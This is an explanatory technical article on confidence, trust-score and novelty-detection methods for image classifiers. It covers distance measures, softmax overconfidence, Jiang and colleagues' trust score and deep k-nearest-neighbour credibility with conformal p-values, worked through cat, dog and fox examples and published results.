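# Explaining an image classifier's trust and novelty scores with similar and dissimilar examples

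## What the scores and the examples are meant to tell a viewer

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal numbers, using many labelled pictures, until most of the labels they give are right. A trained classifier still makes mistakes, and it returns a label even when the picture shows something that isn't on the list. Engineers therefore often add a score meant to indicate whether the label deserves trust or whether the picture is unlike the training data. A score alone explains little, so some engineers also show the new picture beside known ones that are most like it, least like it, or typical of a class. They hope these examples will help a viewer judge the label better.

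Suppose someone trains a classifier only on photographs of cats and dogs, then gives it a photograph of a fox. Its only possible answers are "cat" and "dog", and it returns "dog".

### From pixels to embeddings

The network receives the photograph as a list of pixel values. A colour picture 32 pixels on a side is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the space of all such lists is the input space. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The layer before the output layer produces the image's embedding, and the space of embeddings is the latent space. The output layer turns the embedding into one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. In *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) divide the network into an encoder, which maps images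 to embeddings, and a head, which maps embeddings to labels. Training the classifier produces both, so a score can use the encoder without retraining.

A single embedding has little meaning until it is compared with a reference set, a collection of known images with precomputed embeddings. These are usually the training images or a subset of them, called a coreset. Bhaskhar and colleagues drew their coreset at random from every class and found that 2% of the training images served almost as well as all of them. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) note in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that distances can also be computed from raw inputs or the activations of any layer, and their experiments suggest that this choice affects how useful the score is.

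### Three distances

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the fox's embedding is (6, 8), and the average embeddings in the reference set are (3, 4) for dogs and (9, 4) for cats.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. The fox differs from the average dog by 3 on the first number and 4 on the second, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The fox's distance to the average cat is also 5.

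Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For fox and dog, the similarity is (6·3 + 8·4)/(10·5) = 1, so the distance is 0, because the fox's vector has the same direction as the average dog's and is twice as long. For fox and cat, the similarity is 86/(10·9.85), or about 0.87, so the distance is about 0.13.

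Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of a class, in units of that class's spread. If the two numbers are uncorrelated among dogs and have standard deviations of 1.5 and 4, the fox is 2 standard deviations from the average dog on the first and 1 on the second, so its distance is √(2² + 1²), about 2.24. If the standard deviations for cats are 3 and 1, the fox is √(1² + 4²), about 4.12, from the average cat. In general, the squared distance is (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ), where u is the embedding, μ the class mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records the spreads and any correlations.

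| From the fox at (6, 8) | To the average dog (3, 4) | To the average cat (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.24 | 4.12 |

Whether the fox is "closer to dogs" depends on the distance measure and on how it is computed. Bhaskhar and colleagues estimate a covariance matrix for each class, whereas Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, pool one across all classes. With a pooled matrix, and still no correlation between features, the comparison would again be a tie.

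### Softmax confidence on an unfamiliar image

Most classifiers already produce a number that seems to show how much to trust a prediction: the softmax confidence, which is the probability given to the predicted class. The softmax function calculates each class's probability by raising e to the power of its logit and dividing by the sum of these values for all classes. If the fox gets a logit of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the classifier predicts "dog" with a softmax confidence of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88.

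The fox gets 88% partly because the probabilities must sum to one, with no option for "none of the above". As *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out, the model must therefore assign every input to some class, however anomalous the input is. Softmax also discards information because it uses only the gap between logits. Logits of 13 and 11 would give the same 0.88 as logits of 3 and 1, although the first pair may reflect much more evidence. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) gives two sets of logits that share a probability of 0.88 under softmax but fall to about 0.60 and 0.38 under a modified version that takes their absolute size into account. The exponential in softmax also exaggerates differences, so widening the fox's gap from 2 to 4 would raise 0.88 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution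 Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many confident errors to this fast growth. When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%.

The deeper reason is that the network is trained only to separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel even an airplane if the image contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. A fox's long muzzle would be enough to cause the same error.

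In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line leading outwards eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits almost always grow with distance, so confidence approaches 100%. But pixel values are bounded, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) goes further and argues that low-dimensional pictures of runaway confidence are misleading. It describes confidence in deep networks as depending on how strong the features in the embedding are and how familiar their combination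 is. On that account, a fox scores high when its features are strong and combine roughly as a dog's do.

The effect is also large with recent networks. Chen and colleagues put a simple classification layer on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained it on three collections of plankton images. Accuracy on the known classes was 96% to 98%. On images from classes they had left out of training, mean confidence was still 0.71 to 0.82, and 28% to 50% of those images received a confidence above 0.90.

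### AUROC and FPR95

Known plankton had a higher mean confidence, 0.96 to 0.97. A score can therefore be misleading at face value and still rank images usefully, and researchers mostly evaluate scores by how well they rank images.

In a made-up example, ten photographs each get a novelty score. Five show familiar animals, cats and dogs, and five show foxes, which should score higher. The cats and dogs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the foxes score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

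AUROC is the chance that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one. There are 25 pairs of one fox and one pet. The foxes at 8, 9 and 10 each score higher than all five pets, and the foxes at 5 and 6 each score higher than four. The fox therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

FPR95 is the share of novel images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar images. With only five pets, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to admit the unusual pet at 7. It then also admits the foxes at 5 and 6, which makes FPR95 40%. A threshold of 4 would have kept out every fox and rejected only that one pet. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many novel images at the threshold used in practice.

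Both patterns occur in practice. Softmax confidence, inverted to serve as a novelty score, reached an AUROC of 88% to 92% on the three plankton collections, the best of the scores that Chen and colleagues compared. But Li, Lu and colleagues ran 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores computed from logits, which means that most novel images were accepted as known. Such figures are not always comparable between papers. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same name for a different quantity, the share of known images lost when the threshold is set to reject 95% of *unknown* images.

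### Confidence, trust and novelty

The classifier is fairly confident in its prediction for the fox, at 0.88, but the prediction cannot be right because "fox" is not on the list. The image is also novel.

Confidence, novelty and correctness can vary separately. A photograph of a cat and a dog asleep on one sofa may get 0.5 for each label, although nothing about the scene is novel. A fluffy Pomeranian may be labelled "cat" at 0.95, a confident error on a familiar kind of image. A pencil drawing of a dog, given to a network that has only processed photographs, is novel in style but may still get the right label. Researchers call the drawing a covariate shift, because the correct label stays the same when the style changes. They call the fox a semantic shift, because none of the available labels fits it.

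Uncertainty about which label fits an image differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li, Lu and colleagues found that scores based on logits barely separated these ordinary images from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Being good at flagging novel images does not guarantee being good at detecting errors on familiar ones, or vice versa. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared standard training with an augmentation method called CutMix on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. CutMix made the network better at flagging handwritten digits as novel but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar pictures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise reported that methods known for better novelty detection did not necessarily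 detect errors better.

Li, Sha and colleagues therefore use two scores in sequence. The system first checks whether the image is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the kind of data used in training. Only if the image passes does the system use a second threshold to decide whether to accept the label. The fox should fail the first check. The gain from using two scores was modest, and smallest for near-OOD images, which closely resemble the training classes, as a fox resembles a dog. On CIFAR-100, a combined measure of correct acceptances (100 is perfect) rose from 57.0 to at most 59.2 with far-OOD images in the test, and from 67.4 to at most 67.7 with near-OOD images.

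For a person looking at example images, it matters why a label might be wrong. Seeing that an image resembles other dogs might settle a doubt between cat and dog, but it doesn't rule out an animal that isn't among the classifier's classes. An operator who only wants wrong labels stopped may not care about the reason, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) groups all these tasks under the single goal of filtering out wrong predictions. The name of a score is not a reliable guide to which kind of error it was tested on. Jiang and colleagues tested their trust score, which compares the distances to the predicted class and to the nearest other class, on whether predictions were correct. Bhaskhar and colleagues tested their mistrust score mainly on whether it flagged images from other sources, which is closer to novelty.

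### The inference from likeness to trust

Bhaskhar and colleagues give a typical case of explanation by example. A handwritten 4 receives a trust score of 0.97, and the viewer sees it beside the closest and farthest images from the coreset. According to the explanation, the prediction can be trusted because the new digit resembles highly trusted samples and differs from poorly trusted ones. This reasoning depends on five premises.

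1. **Closeness to known images of the predicted class is evidence that the prediction is right.** Otherwise a row of similar dogs would have no bearing on the label "dog". Jiang and colleagues build a version of this into their mathematical guarantee: they assume that an image sufficiently closer to one class than to another, as a ratio of distances, more probably belongs to the closer one.

2. **Distance from all known images is evidence of novelty.** Bhaskhar and colleagues assume that a well-trained encoder puts novel inputs farther out than familiar ones, and *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) describes the same assumption behind distance-based detectors in general. The viewer needs it for reassurance as much as for alarm. If being far away makes novelty more probable, being near must make it less probable, though possibly by very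 little.

3. **The images shown are those that produced the score.** A designer can compute a score from class averages and then pick individual pictures by some other rule. The pictures would illustrate the score without accounting for it, and a viewer who examined them would be checking the wrong thing.

4. **Closeness in latent space corresponds to visible likeness.** The score usually compares embeddings, while the viewer compares pictures. The two could come apart because a network can ignore whatever does not help it to classify. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) has a toy case with two input features, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. Training gives the network no reason to register the second at all, even when it takes the value 1,000 and every training value was near zero.

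5. **People who see the images judge the prediction better.** Jiang and colleagues suggest showing trust scores to users to help them gauge whether to trust the system, and Bhaskhar and colleagues expect practitioners to compare the new sample with its neighbours. The other four premises concern the score and the pictures. They could all hold while viewers simply approved whatever came with a reassuring row of examples.

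For the fox, the nearest reference images might well be Shiba Inus, dogs with orange fur and pointed ears. The viewer would correctly see a strong likeness, even though the label is wrong.

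## The trust score: comparing distances to the predicted class and its nearest rival

Under Premise 1, closeness to known images of the predicted class is evidence for the prediction, but whether a distance counts as close depends on how far away the other classes are. If the nearest known dog image is 8 units from a new photograph, the label "dog" looks reasonable when the nearest cat image is 30 units away and doubtful when it is only 4. Jiang and colleagues therefore defined their trust score as the distance from the new image to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class.

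### Filtering, then dividing

The program first removes isolated training images from each class, because a single stray image could otherwise determine the score. For each dog image, it finds the smallest ball around the image's embedding that contains k dog embeddings, counting the image's own. The radius of that ball, called the k-nearest-neighbour radius, is larger where dogs are sparser. The program drops the fraction α of dogs with the largest radii, then does the same for cats. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and tried ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for α, keeping the value that worked best on the training data.

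Five training images labelled "dog" might have the one-number embeddings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 14. With k = 3, their radii are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 11, so an α of 0.2 removes the image at 14. In this example, that image is a mislabelled cat, and the nearest correctly labelled cat is at 15. The classifier then labels a new photograph of a cat, with an embedding of 14.2, as "dog". Without the filter, the score would be 0.8/0.2 = 4, which strongly supports the wrong label. With the filter, the nearest dog is at 4, and the score falls to 0.8/10.2, or about 0.08.

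The filter can't distinguish a cat mislabelled as a dog from a dog of a rare breed, so it can also remove correctly labelled images. If the image at distance 14 showed a hairless dog, removing it would lower the trust score of the next hairless dog, even when the classifier labels that dog correctly.

After filtering, the program divides a photograph's distance to the nearest remaining image from any other class by its distance to the nearest remaining image from the predicted class. Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" for two photographs. The first is 4 units from the nearest remaining cat and 8 from the nearest remaining dog, so its score is 4/8 = 0.5. The second is 12 units from the nearest cat and 4 from the nearest dog, so its score is 12/4 = 3. A score above 1 means that the nearest remaining image has the predicted label, and a score below 1 means that it has a different one. The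 trust score therefore measures the degree to which the classifier agrees with a much simpler one that copies the label of the nearest remaining image.

Each score depends on two known images, so these are the obvious ones to display. For the score of 0.5, they are the cat at distance 4 (the nearest unlike neighbour) and the dog at distance 8 (the nearest like neighbour). Showing only dogs would not explain the low score. For the score of 3, they are the dog at distance 4 and the cat at distance 12. The cat matters here too, because the score would be only 1 if a cat were as close as the dog. Both images must come from the filtered set. In the example with the mislabelled cat, the image at distance 14 is the closest one labelled "dog", but after filtering it has no effect on the score.

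Jiang and colleagues also allow measuring the distance to a class average instead of to a nearest neighbour. The measured distance then doesn't correspond to any single picture. For the fox, the class averages used earlier give a trust score of 5/5 = 1 with Euclidean distance and 4.12/2.24, or about 1.84, with Mahalanobis distance. Cosine distance gives no finite score because the distance to the average dog is zero.

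### What the theorem covers

Jiang and colleagues proved that, given enough training data, a classifier with a high trust score on an image very probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and one with a low trust score very probably disagrees. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best possible classifier for a task because it always picks the label with the highest true probability for each image.

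The proof needs the assumption from premise 1, with a fixed margin γ. It assumes that if an image's distance to one class, divided by its distance to another, is below 1 − γ, then the closer class is the more probable label. These distances are measured to the true dense regions of the classes. With γ = 0.2 and unlimited data, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement with the best possible classifier, and a score above 1.25 implies agreement. A score in between implies neither. With limited data, the training images only approximate the true regions, so the theorem adds an allowance for that error. If the error is 1 unit, the cut-off for the photograph that scored 0.5 moves from 0.8 to about 0.63, and the cut-off for the one that scored 3 moves from 1.25 to about 1.43, so both scores stay on the same side of their cut-offs.

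The theorem assumes a version of premise 1, so it isn't independent evidence for that premise. It shows only that if relative closeness to the true class regions indicates the more probable label, a finite sample is enough to make use of this. One part of the bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/2d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Halving that part takes 16 times as many examples when d is 2 and about a million times as many when d is 10. But Jiang and colleagues showed that d can be far smaller than the number of pixels or embedding entries, and that the bound still holds when some noise spreads the data into the other dimensions.

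Agreeing with the best possible classifier also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose 55% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show dogs and 45% show cats. The best possible classifier answers "dog" every time and is wrong on 45% of them. Another classifier that answers "dog" may receive a high trust score without violating the theorem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the guarantee as a way to detect unreasonable decisions, not all misclassifications.

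The theorem doesn't help detect that the fox is neither a cat nor a dog, because it assumes that every image belongs to one of the listed classes. Even the best possible cat-dog classifier must answer "cat" or "dog", so agreement with it would show only that "dog" was the better of two wrong answers.

### Tests from 2018 and 2019

Jiang and colleagues began with five small datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They tested a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) and logistic regression on each dataset. They ranked the test examples by trust score and checked how many predictions were right among the top 20%, the top 10% and so on. They also reversed the ranking and counted errors among the lowest-scoring examples.

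The trust score gave higher precision than the classifier's own confidence on all of these datasets and models. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes. That ratio ignores the classifier's prediction and measures only how ambiguous an example is, so the extra gain came from checking whether the neighbours agreed with the classifier.

But the trust score's advantage over confidence depended on the classifier. When Jiang and colleagues trained a network for longer on a dataset of digits, its accuracy rose and the advantage shrank. A weak classifier makes more mistakes that a comparison with neighbours can catch.

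The four image datasets were harder. The networks reached accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN (colour photographs of house-number digits), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues computed distances using the logits, the layer before them, and a version of that layer compressed to 20 numbers. They concluded that on such high-dimensional data the trust score may offer little or no improvement over confidence, and called the outcome on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result".

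High accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-100 network made by far the most mistakes and so left the most room for improvement. The dimension of the data is one likely cause. The number of classes may be another, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and the nearest of 99 rival classes may well be close by chance. Although Jiang and colleagues generally found later layers more useful, they saw little difference between layers in these four tests. They also skipped the filter for images to save computation, and restoring it did not help. The theorem assumes a filter that removes more than the share of noisy examples, so it does not strictly cover the version they ran on images.

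Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) independently repeated the comparison in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, using similar networks and the original trust-score code. Here AUROC measures how well a score separates correct predictions from errors, instead of familiar images from novel ones.

| Network and dataset | Softmax confidence, AUROC | Trust score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
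| Fully connected network, MNIST | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Small convolutional network, SVHN | 93.2% | 92.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 84.2% |

The trust score did better only for the simplest network. The gain there was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on finding the rare errors, than in AUROC. That area rose from 37.7% to 52.2%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 45.4% to 38.1%. Corbière and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, and it did better than both scores in every row.

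They offer two explanations for the weak results. Searching a large training set for neighbours takes a lot of computation, and local distances become less meaningful as the number of dimensions grows. The search was especially demanding in their test on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and every training pixel is a potential neighbour. They kept only a small sample of pixels, and the trust score's AUROC was 68.3%, against 84.4% for confidence. We can learn little about the ratio itself from that result, since most of the reference set was missing.

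### Software and later applications

The method remained in use, partly because it works with any classifier and needs only labelled examples and predictions. Seldon, a software company, includes it in its Alibi library and recommends it for low- to medium-dimensional data. In Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, the classifier is deliberately simple and gets 88.6% of the test digits right. A separate network, an autoencoder, learns to compress each digit to 64 numbers and reconstruct it, and the score uses distances between the compressed digits. The software returns the score and the closest class other than the predicted one.

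The five lowest scores in Seldon's example belonged to misclassified digits, and the closest other class was the correct one. The five highest belonged to clear examples of the digit 1. Some errors that the classifier made with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 also had low trust scores, and in general the trust score ranked correct predictions better than confidence did. This fits the earlier pattern, in which weak classifiers benefit most from the trust score. The example measures distance to the fifth-nearest image of each class, so displaying only the nearest images would not show the ones that determine the score.

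Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, applied trust scores to counterfactual explanations, which are images that would have received a different label, such as an altered 3 that the network classifies as a 5. They used the scores to check whether these images resembled real examples of their new class. In one case, a network had misclassified a 5 as a 3. The explanation that used the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest real training image of a 5, had a trust score of 1.18, while a blurry image generated by another method scored 1.00. The nearest unlike neighbour has an advantage in this comparison because it is a real training image.

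### Evidence from larger and pretrained networks

The tests of 2018 and 2019 used small images and networks that are now old. A more recent evaluation suggests that the score is somewhat informative on larger image collections. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, computed it from the layer before the output, without filtering, for networks trained on ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. They also used versions of both collections in which some classes have very few images.

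The rank of an image's true class is its position in the network's ordering of the labels, from most to least probable. A rank of 1 means that the prediction was right, and a large rank number means that the network gave the true class a low probability. A correlation of −1 between trust score and rank would mean that higher scores always went with lower rank numbers. The rank correlation was −0.53 on ImageNet and −0.43 on Places365, and −0.47 and −0.29 on the versions of these datasets with rare classes. Higher trust scores therefore tend to go with lower rank numbers, but the correlation is far too weak to establish whether a single prediction is right.

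Kaur and colleagues used the score to improve conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. Engineers choose how often the set should contain the true label, which in this case was 90% of the time. A standard method can meet that target on average while including the true label too often for easy images and not often enough for hard ones. Kaur and colleagues let the threshold for including a label depend on both confidence and trust score. They grouped ImageNet photographs by confidence and by the rank of the true class, and measured how far each group's rate of including the true label was from 90%. The average gap fell from 33.1 to 23.7 percentage points, but the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. On Places365, the gap fell from 25.6 to 22.1 points and the sets grew only from 14.2 labels to 16.0.

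These results show that the trust score can be useful alongside confidence. Kaur and colleagues did not test whether the score ranks errors better than confidence alone, so the negative result on CIFAR-100 still stands, though it applies only to a type of network that has since been superseded.

An encoder pretrained on a large, general collection of images might supply better or worse distances than the classifier's own layers. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) examines a different trust score, for computer-generated microscope images of cells. The score's correlation with a separate measure of image quality was about 0.05 with embeddings from OpenPhenom, an encoder made for such images, and 0.80 on the same images with embeddings from SigLIP, a general-purpose encoder. The paper's explanation, which also applies to Jiang and colleagues'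 ratio, is that a classifier needs only a few directions in latent space that separate the classes, while a distance adds up differences in all directions, including those unrelated to the label.

*CANDOR* (2026) proposes a test of the encoder before anyone trains a classifier on it. For a medical image, the test compares the distance to the nearest images with the same label and the distance to the nearest images with a different label, using only images acquired in the same way. Without that restriction, two scans might be neighbours because they came from the same machine. The two distances are much like those in the trust score, but the test evaluates the encoder rather than an individual prediction.

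Some newer methods have the same aim but don't use the ratio. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) borrows the title of the 2018 paper but uses a different score. This score is used to detect mistakes by CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text, with help from a second image encoder such as DINOv2.

### When both distances are large

The trust score depends only on relative distance, so it doesn't show whether an image is far from everything in the reference set. Suppose one photograph lies 1 unit from the nearest dog and 2 from the nearest cat, and another lies 100 units from the nearest dog and 200 from the nearest cat. If the classifier says "dog" for both, both have a trust score of 2. But if most photographs of dogs lie within 3 units of a training dog, the second photograph is unlike anything in the reference set. Being relatively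 closer to dogs is then poor evidence that "dog" is right, so premise 1 fails if "close" means only "closer than the rival".

Unlike an absolute distance, a ratio of distances stays the same if an encoder multiplies every embedding by ten. It also doesn't penalise an image simply for lying in a part of latent space where training images are sparse.

Geometry also limits the problem, because the distance from an image to the nearest cat can't exceed the length of a detour through the nearest dog. If that dog lies g units from its own nearest cat, and the image lies r units from the dog, the trust score is at most (r + g)/r, or 1 + g/r. An image can therefore be 100 units from the nearest dog and 200 from the nearest cat only if that dog is at least 100 units from any cat. If the gap were 10, an image 100 units from the nearest dog could score no more than 1.1. As an image moves away from all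 the training data, its score approaches 1.

The larger risk is an image at a moderate distance from well-separated classes. If dogs usually lie 1 unit apart and the gap to the cats is 50, an image 25 units from the nearest dog can be 75 from the nearest cat and still score 3. Training a classifier tends to push classes apart, so a good classifier may be more prone to this failure than a poor one.

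Delaney and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and also gave it FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. The clothing had significantly lower trust scores than the digits, even though the network was often about 99% confident that a shirt was an 8. They also sorted the images with the local outlier factor, a method that flags points in unusually sparse surroundings. The flagged images had an average trust score of 0.971, close to the value of 1 that the geometry would suggest for images far from the training data. The rest averaged 1.319.

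The trust score was less reliable on pure noise. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports tests in which a network trained on MNIST received images of random pixels. For noise drawn from a uniform distribution, the trust score had an AUROC of 95.1% and an FPR95 of 37.6%. For noise drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the AUROC was 82.2% and the FPR95 was 100%, so every noise image passed as a digit. This could happen if the noise images all scored nearly the same, below most digits but above the least typical ones. Softmax confidence did worse, with AUROCs of 24.1% and 21.2%, because it was usually higher for noise than for real digits.

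The simplest remedy is to report the distance to the predicted class next to the ratio. A distance of 100 means little to a viewer, so an engineer would compare it with the same distance for dog photographs that the classifier did not train on. The image at 1 and 2 might then appear with the note "closer to a known dog than 70% of ordinary dogs are", and the image at 100 and 200 with "farther from any known dog than every ordinary dog we tested". The system could reject the second image before anyone looked at its trust score. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) similarly uses absolute distance to keep or discard predictions on ImageNet photographs, based on how near each photograph's neighbours lie in the latent space of a pretrained encoder.

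It seems better to keep the trust and novelty scores separate, because a distance that helps detect unusual images can make a score worse at distinguishing errors from correct predictions. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), distance in latent space had an AUROC for this task 10 percentage points lower than softmax confidence. A score that combined distance with confidence and a related measure was 4 points lower than confidence alone.

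Absolute distance can also fail to measure novelty. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) documents such a failure with skin-lesion images, where the scores had to distinguish images in the training collection from images in a different one. Absolute distance also doesn't help when the encoder places a novel image among familiar ones. If the fox lies 1 unit from a Shiba Inu and 2 from the nearest cat, its trust score is 2 and its distance is typical of an ordinary dog.

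## Credibility: whether neighbouring training images share the predicted label

The trust score depends on the distances to only two known images, so a fox that happens to lie near one Shiba Inu can score well. Checking many neighbours makes such an accident less likely. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed finding the nearest training images at every layer of a network and counting how many have a label other than the one being considered. The credibility score measures how normal that much disagreement is for images of the usual kind.

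### Counting labels and comparing the counts

The program runs every training image through the trained network and stores the output of each layer. It does the same for a new image. At each layer, it then finds the k training images whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the new image's output. Early layers can output tens of thousands of numbers, so Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search that compares the image only with likely candidates. Lehmann and Ebner still describe the method as slow because of this search.

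Papernot and McDaniel include every layer because, they argue, an image starts out among images of its own class, so if the network mislabels it, some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class. The neighbours' labels should change at that layer, and counting labels over all layers can detect the change. The assumption that an image starts out among its own class is reasonable for simple images. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) classified MNIST digits by their nearest neighbours in input space and got 95.74% of the labels right. The assumption is less plausible for photographs, where lighting and background change most of the pixels.

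The nonconformity of a candidate label is the number of neighbours, added up over all layers, that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers λ of (number of neighbours of x at layer λ whose label is not j)

Whether a count of 40 is high depends on the task and the network. The program therefore computes the same count for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled images kept out of training, using each image's true label. The empirical p-value of a candidate label is the fraction of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as large as the new image's. For example, a p-value of 0.4 means that 40% of the calibration images had equal or greater nonconformity.

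The program predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, a definition unrelated to softmax confidence.

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, and the program looks up five neighbours at each of two layers. For a new photograph, seven of the ten neighbours are labelled dog, two are labelled cat and one is labelled rabbit. Ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

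| Candidate label | Neighbours that disagree | Calibration values at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3, 4, 6, 8 | 0.4 |
| Cat | 8 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Rabbit | 9 | none | 0 |

The program predicts "dog" with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9. A fox might instead have four dogs, three cats and three rabbits as neighbours. The nonconformities are then 6, 7 and 7, and the p-values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The program again predicts "dog", but with a credibility of only 0.2. The confidence is still 0.9 because it measures how badly the runner-up label fits, and both "cat" and "rabbit" fit the fox badly. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high for most images, and they concentrated on credibility.

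### What the conformal guarantee covers

Ten calibration images are too few to justify a p-value of 0 for "rabbit". The usual definition adds 1 to both the count and the total, which makes the p-value 1/11, or 0.09, for "rabbit" and 5/11, or 0.45, for "dog". *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) applies this definition to language models. Adding 1 also makes the guarantee exact for a calibration set of any size, as *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out.

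The true label of an ordinary image is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of getting a p-value of 0.1 or less, and the same holds for any other threshold. Credibility is the largest p-value among the labels, so it can't be lower than the true label's. A system that rejects every image with a credibility of 0.1 or less will therefore reject, on average, at most 10% of ordinary images.

"Ordinary" here means that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) explains that engineers usually ensure this by keeping the calibration images out of training, which leaves fewer images to train on. Exchangeability still fails if the new images change, for example because the camera lens gets dirty after calibration.

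*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on programs that flag abnormal images, using ranks that resemble these p-values. On MVTec, a collection of industrial inspection photographs, normal images got low ranks more often than a valid p-value allows, particularly with added noise or JPEG compression, so an operator would have seen more false alarms than the threshold implied. In one of the settings tested on another collection, VisA, normal images got low ranks less often than that limit.

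Even with exchangeable images, the 10% is an average over all classes, and rabbits could be rejected far more often than dogs. To address this, Vellore and Jha describe comparing each candidate label only with calibration images of that class. This takes many calibration images. Papernot and McDaniel used 850 for a task with 43 classes, about 20 per class. With 20 images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or nearly 0.05.

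The guarantee limits how many ordinary images the system rejects. It doesn't limit how many foxes the system accepts, because none of the labels is correct for a fox. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often causes a test to miss what it should detect. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among accepted predictions. *ShiftGuard* uses labelled calibration images to choose acceptance thresholds with a certified upper limit on that rate.

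### Tests on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. They used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 images, or 850 for GTSRB. Replacing the network's predictions with the method's hardly affected accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

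They then gave the two digit networks images unlike the training data.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | MNIST digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | SVHN digits rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The paper's introduction summarises these results as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for softmax. The 10% figure is correct only for MNIST, and the paper reports no such test for GTSRB.

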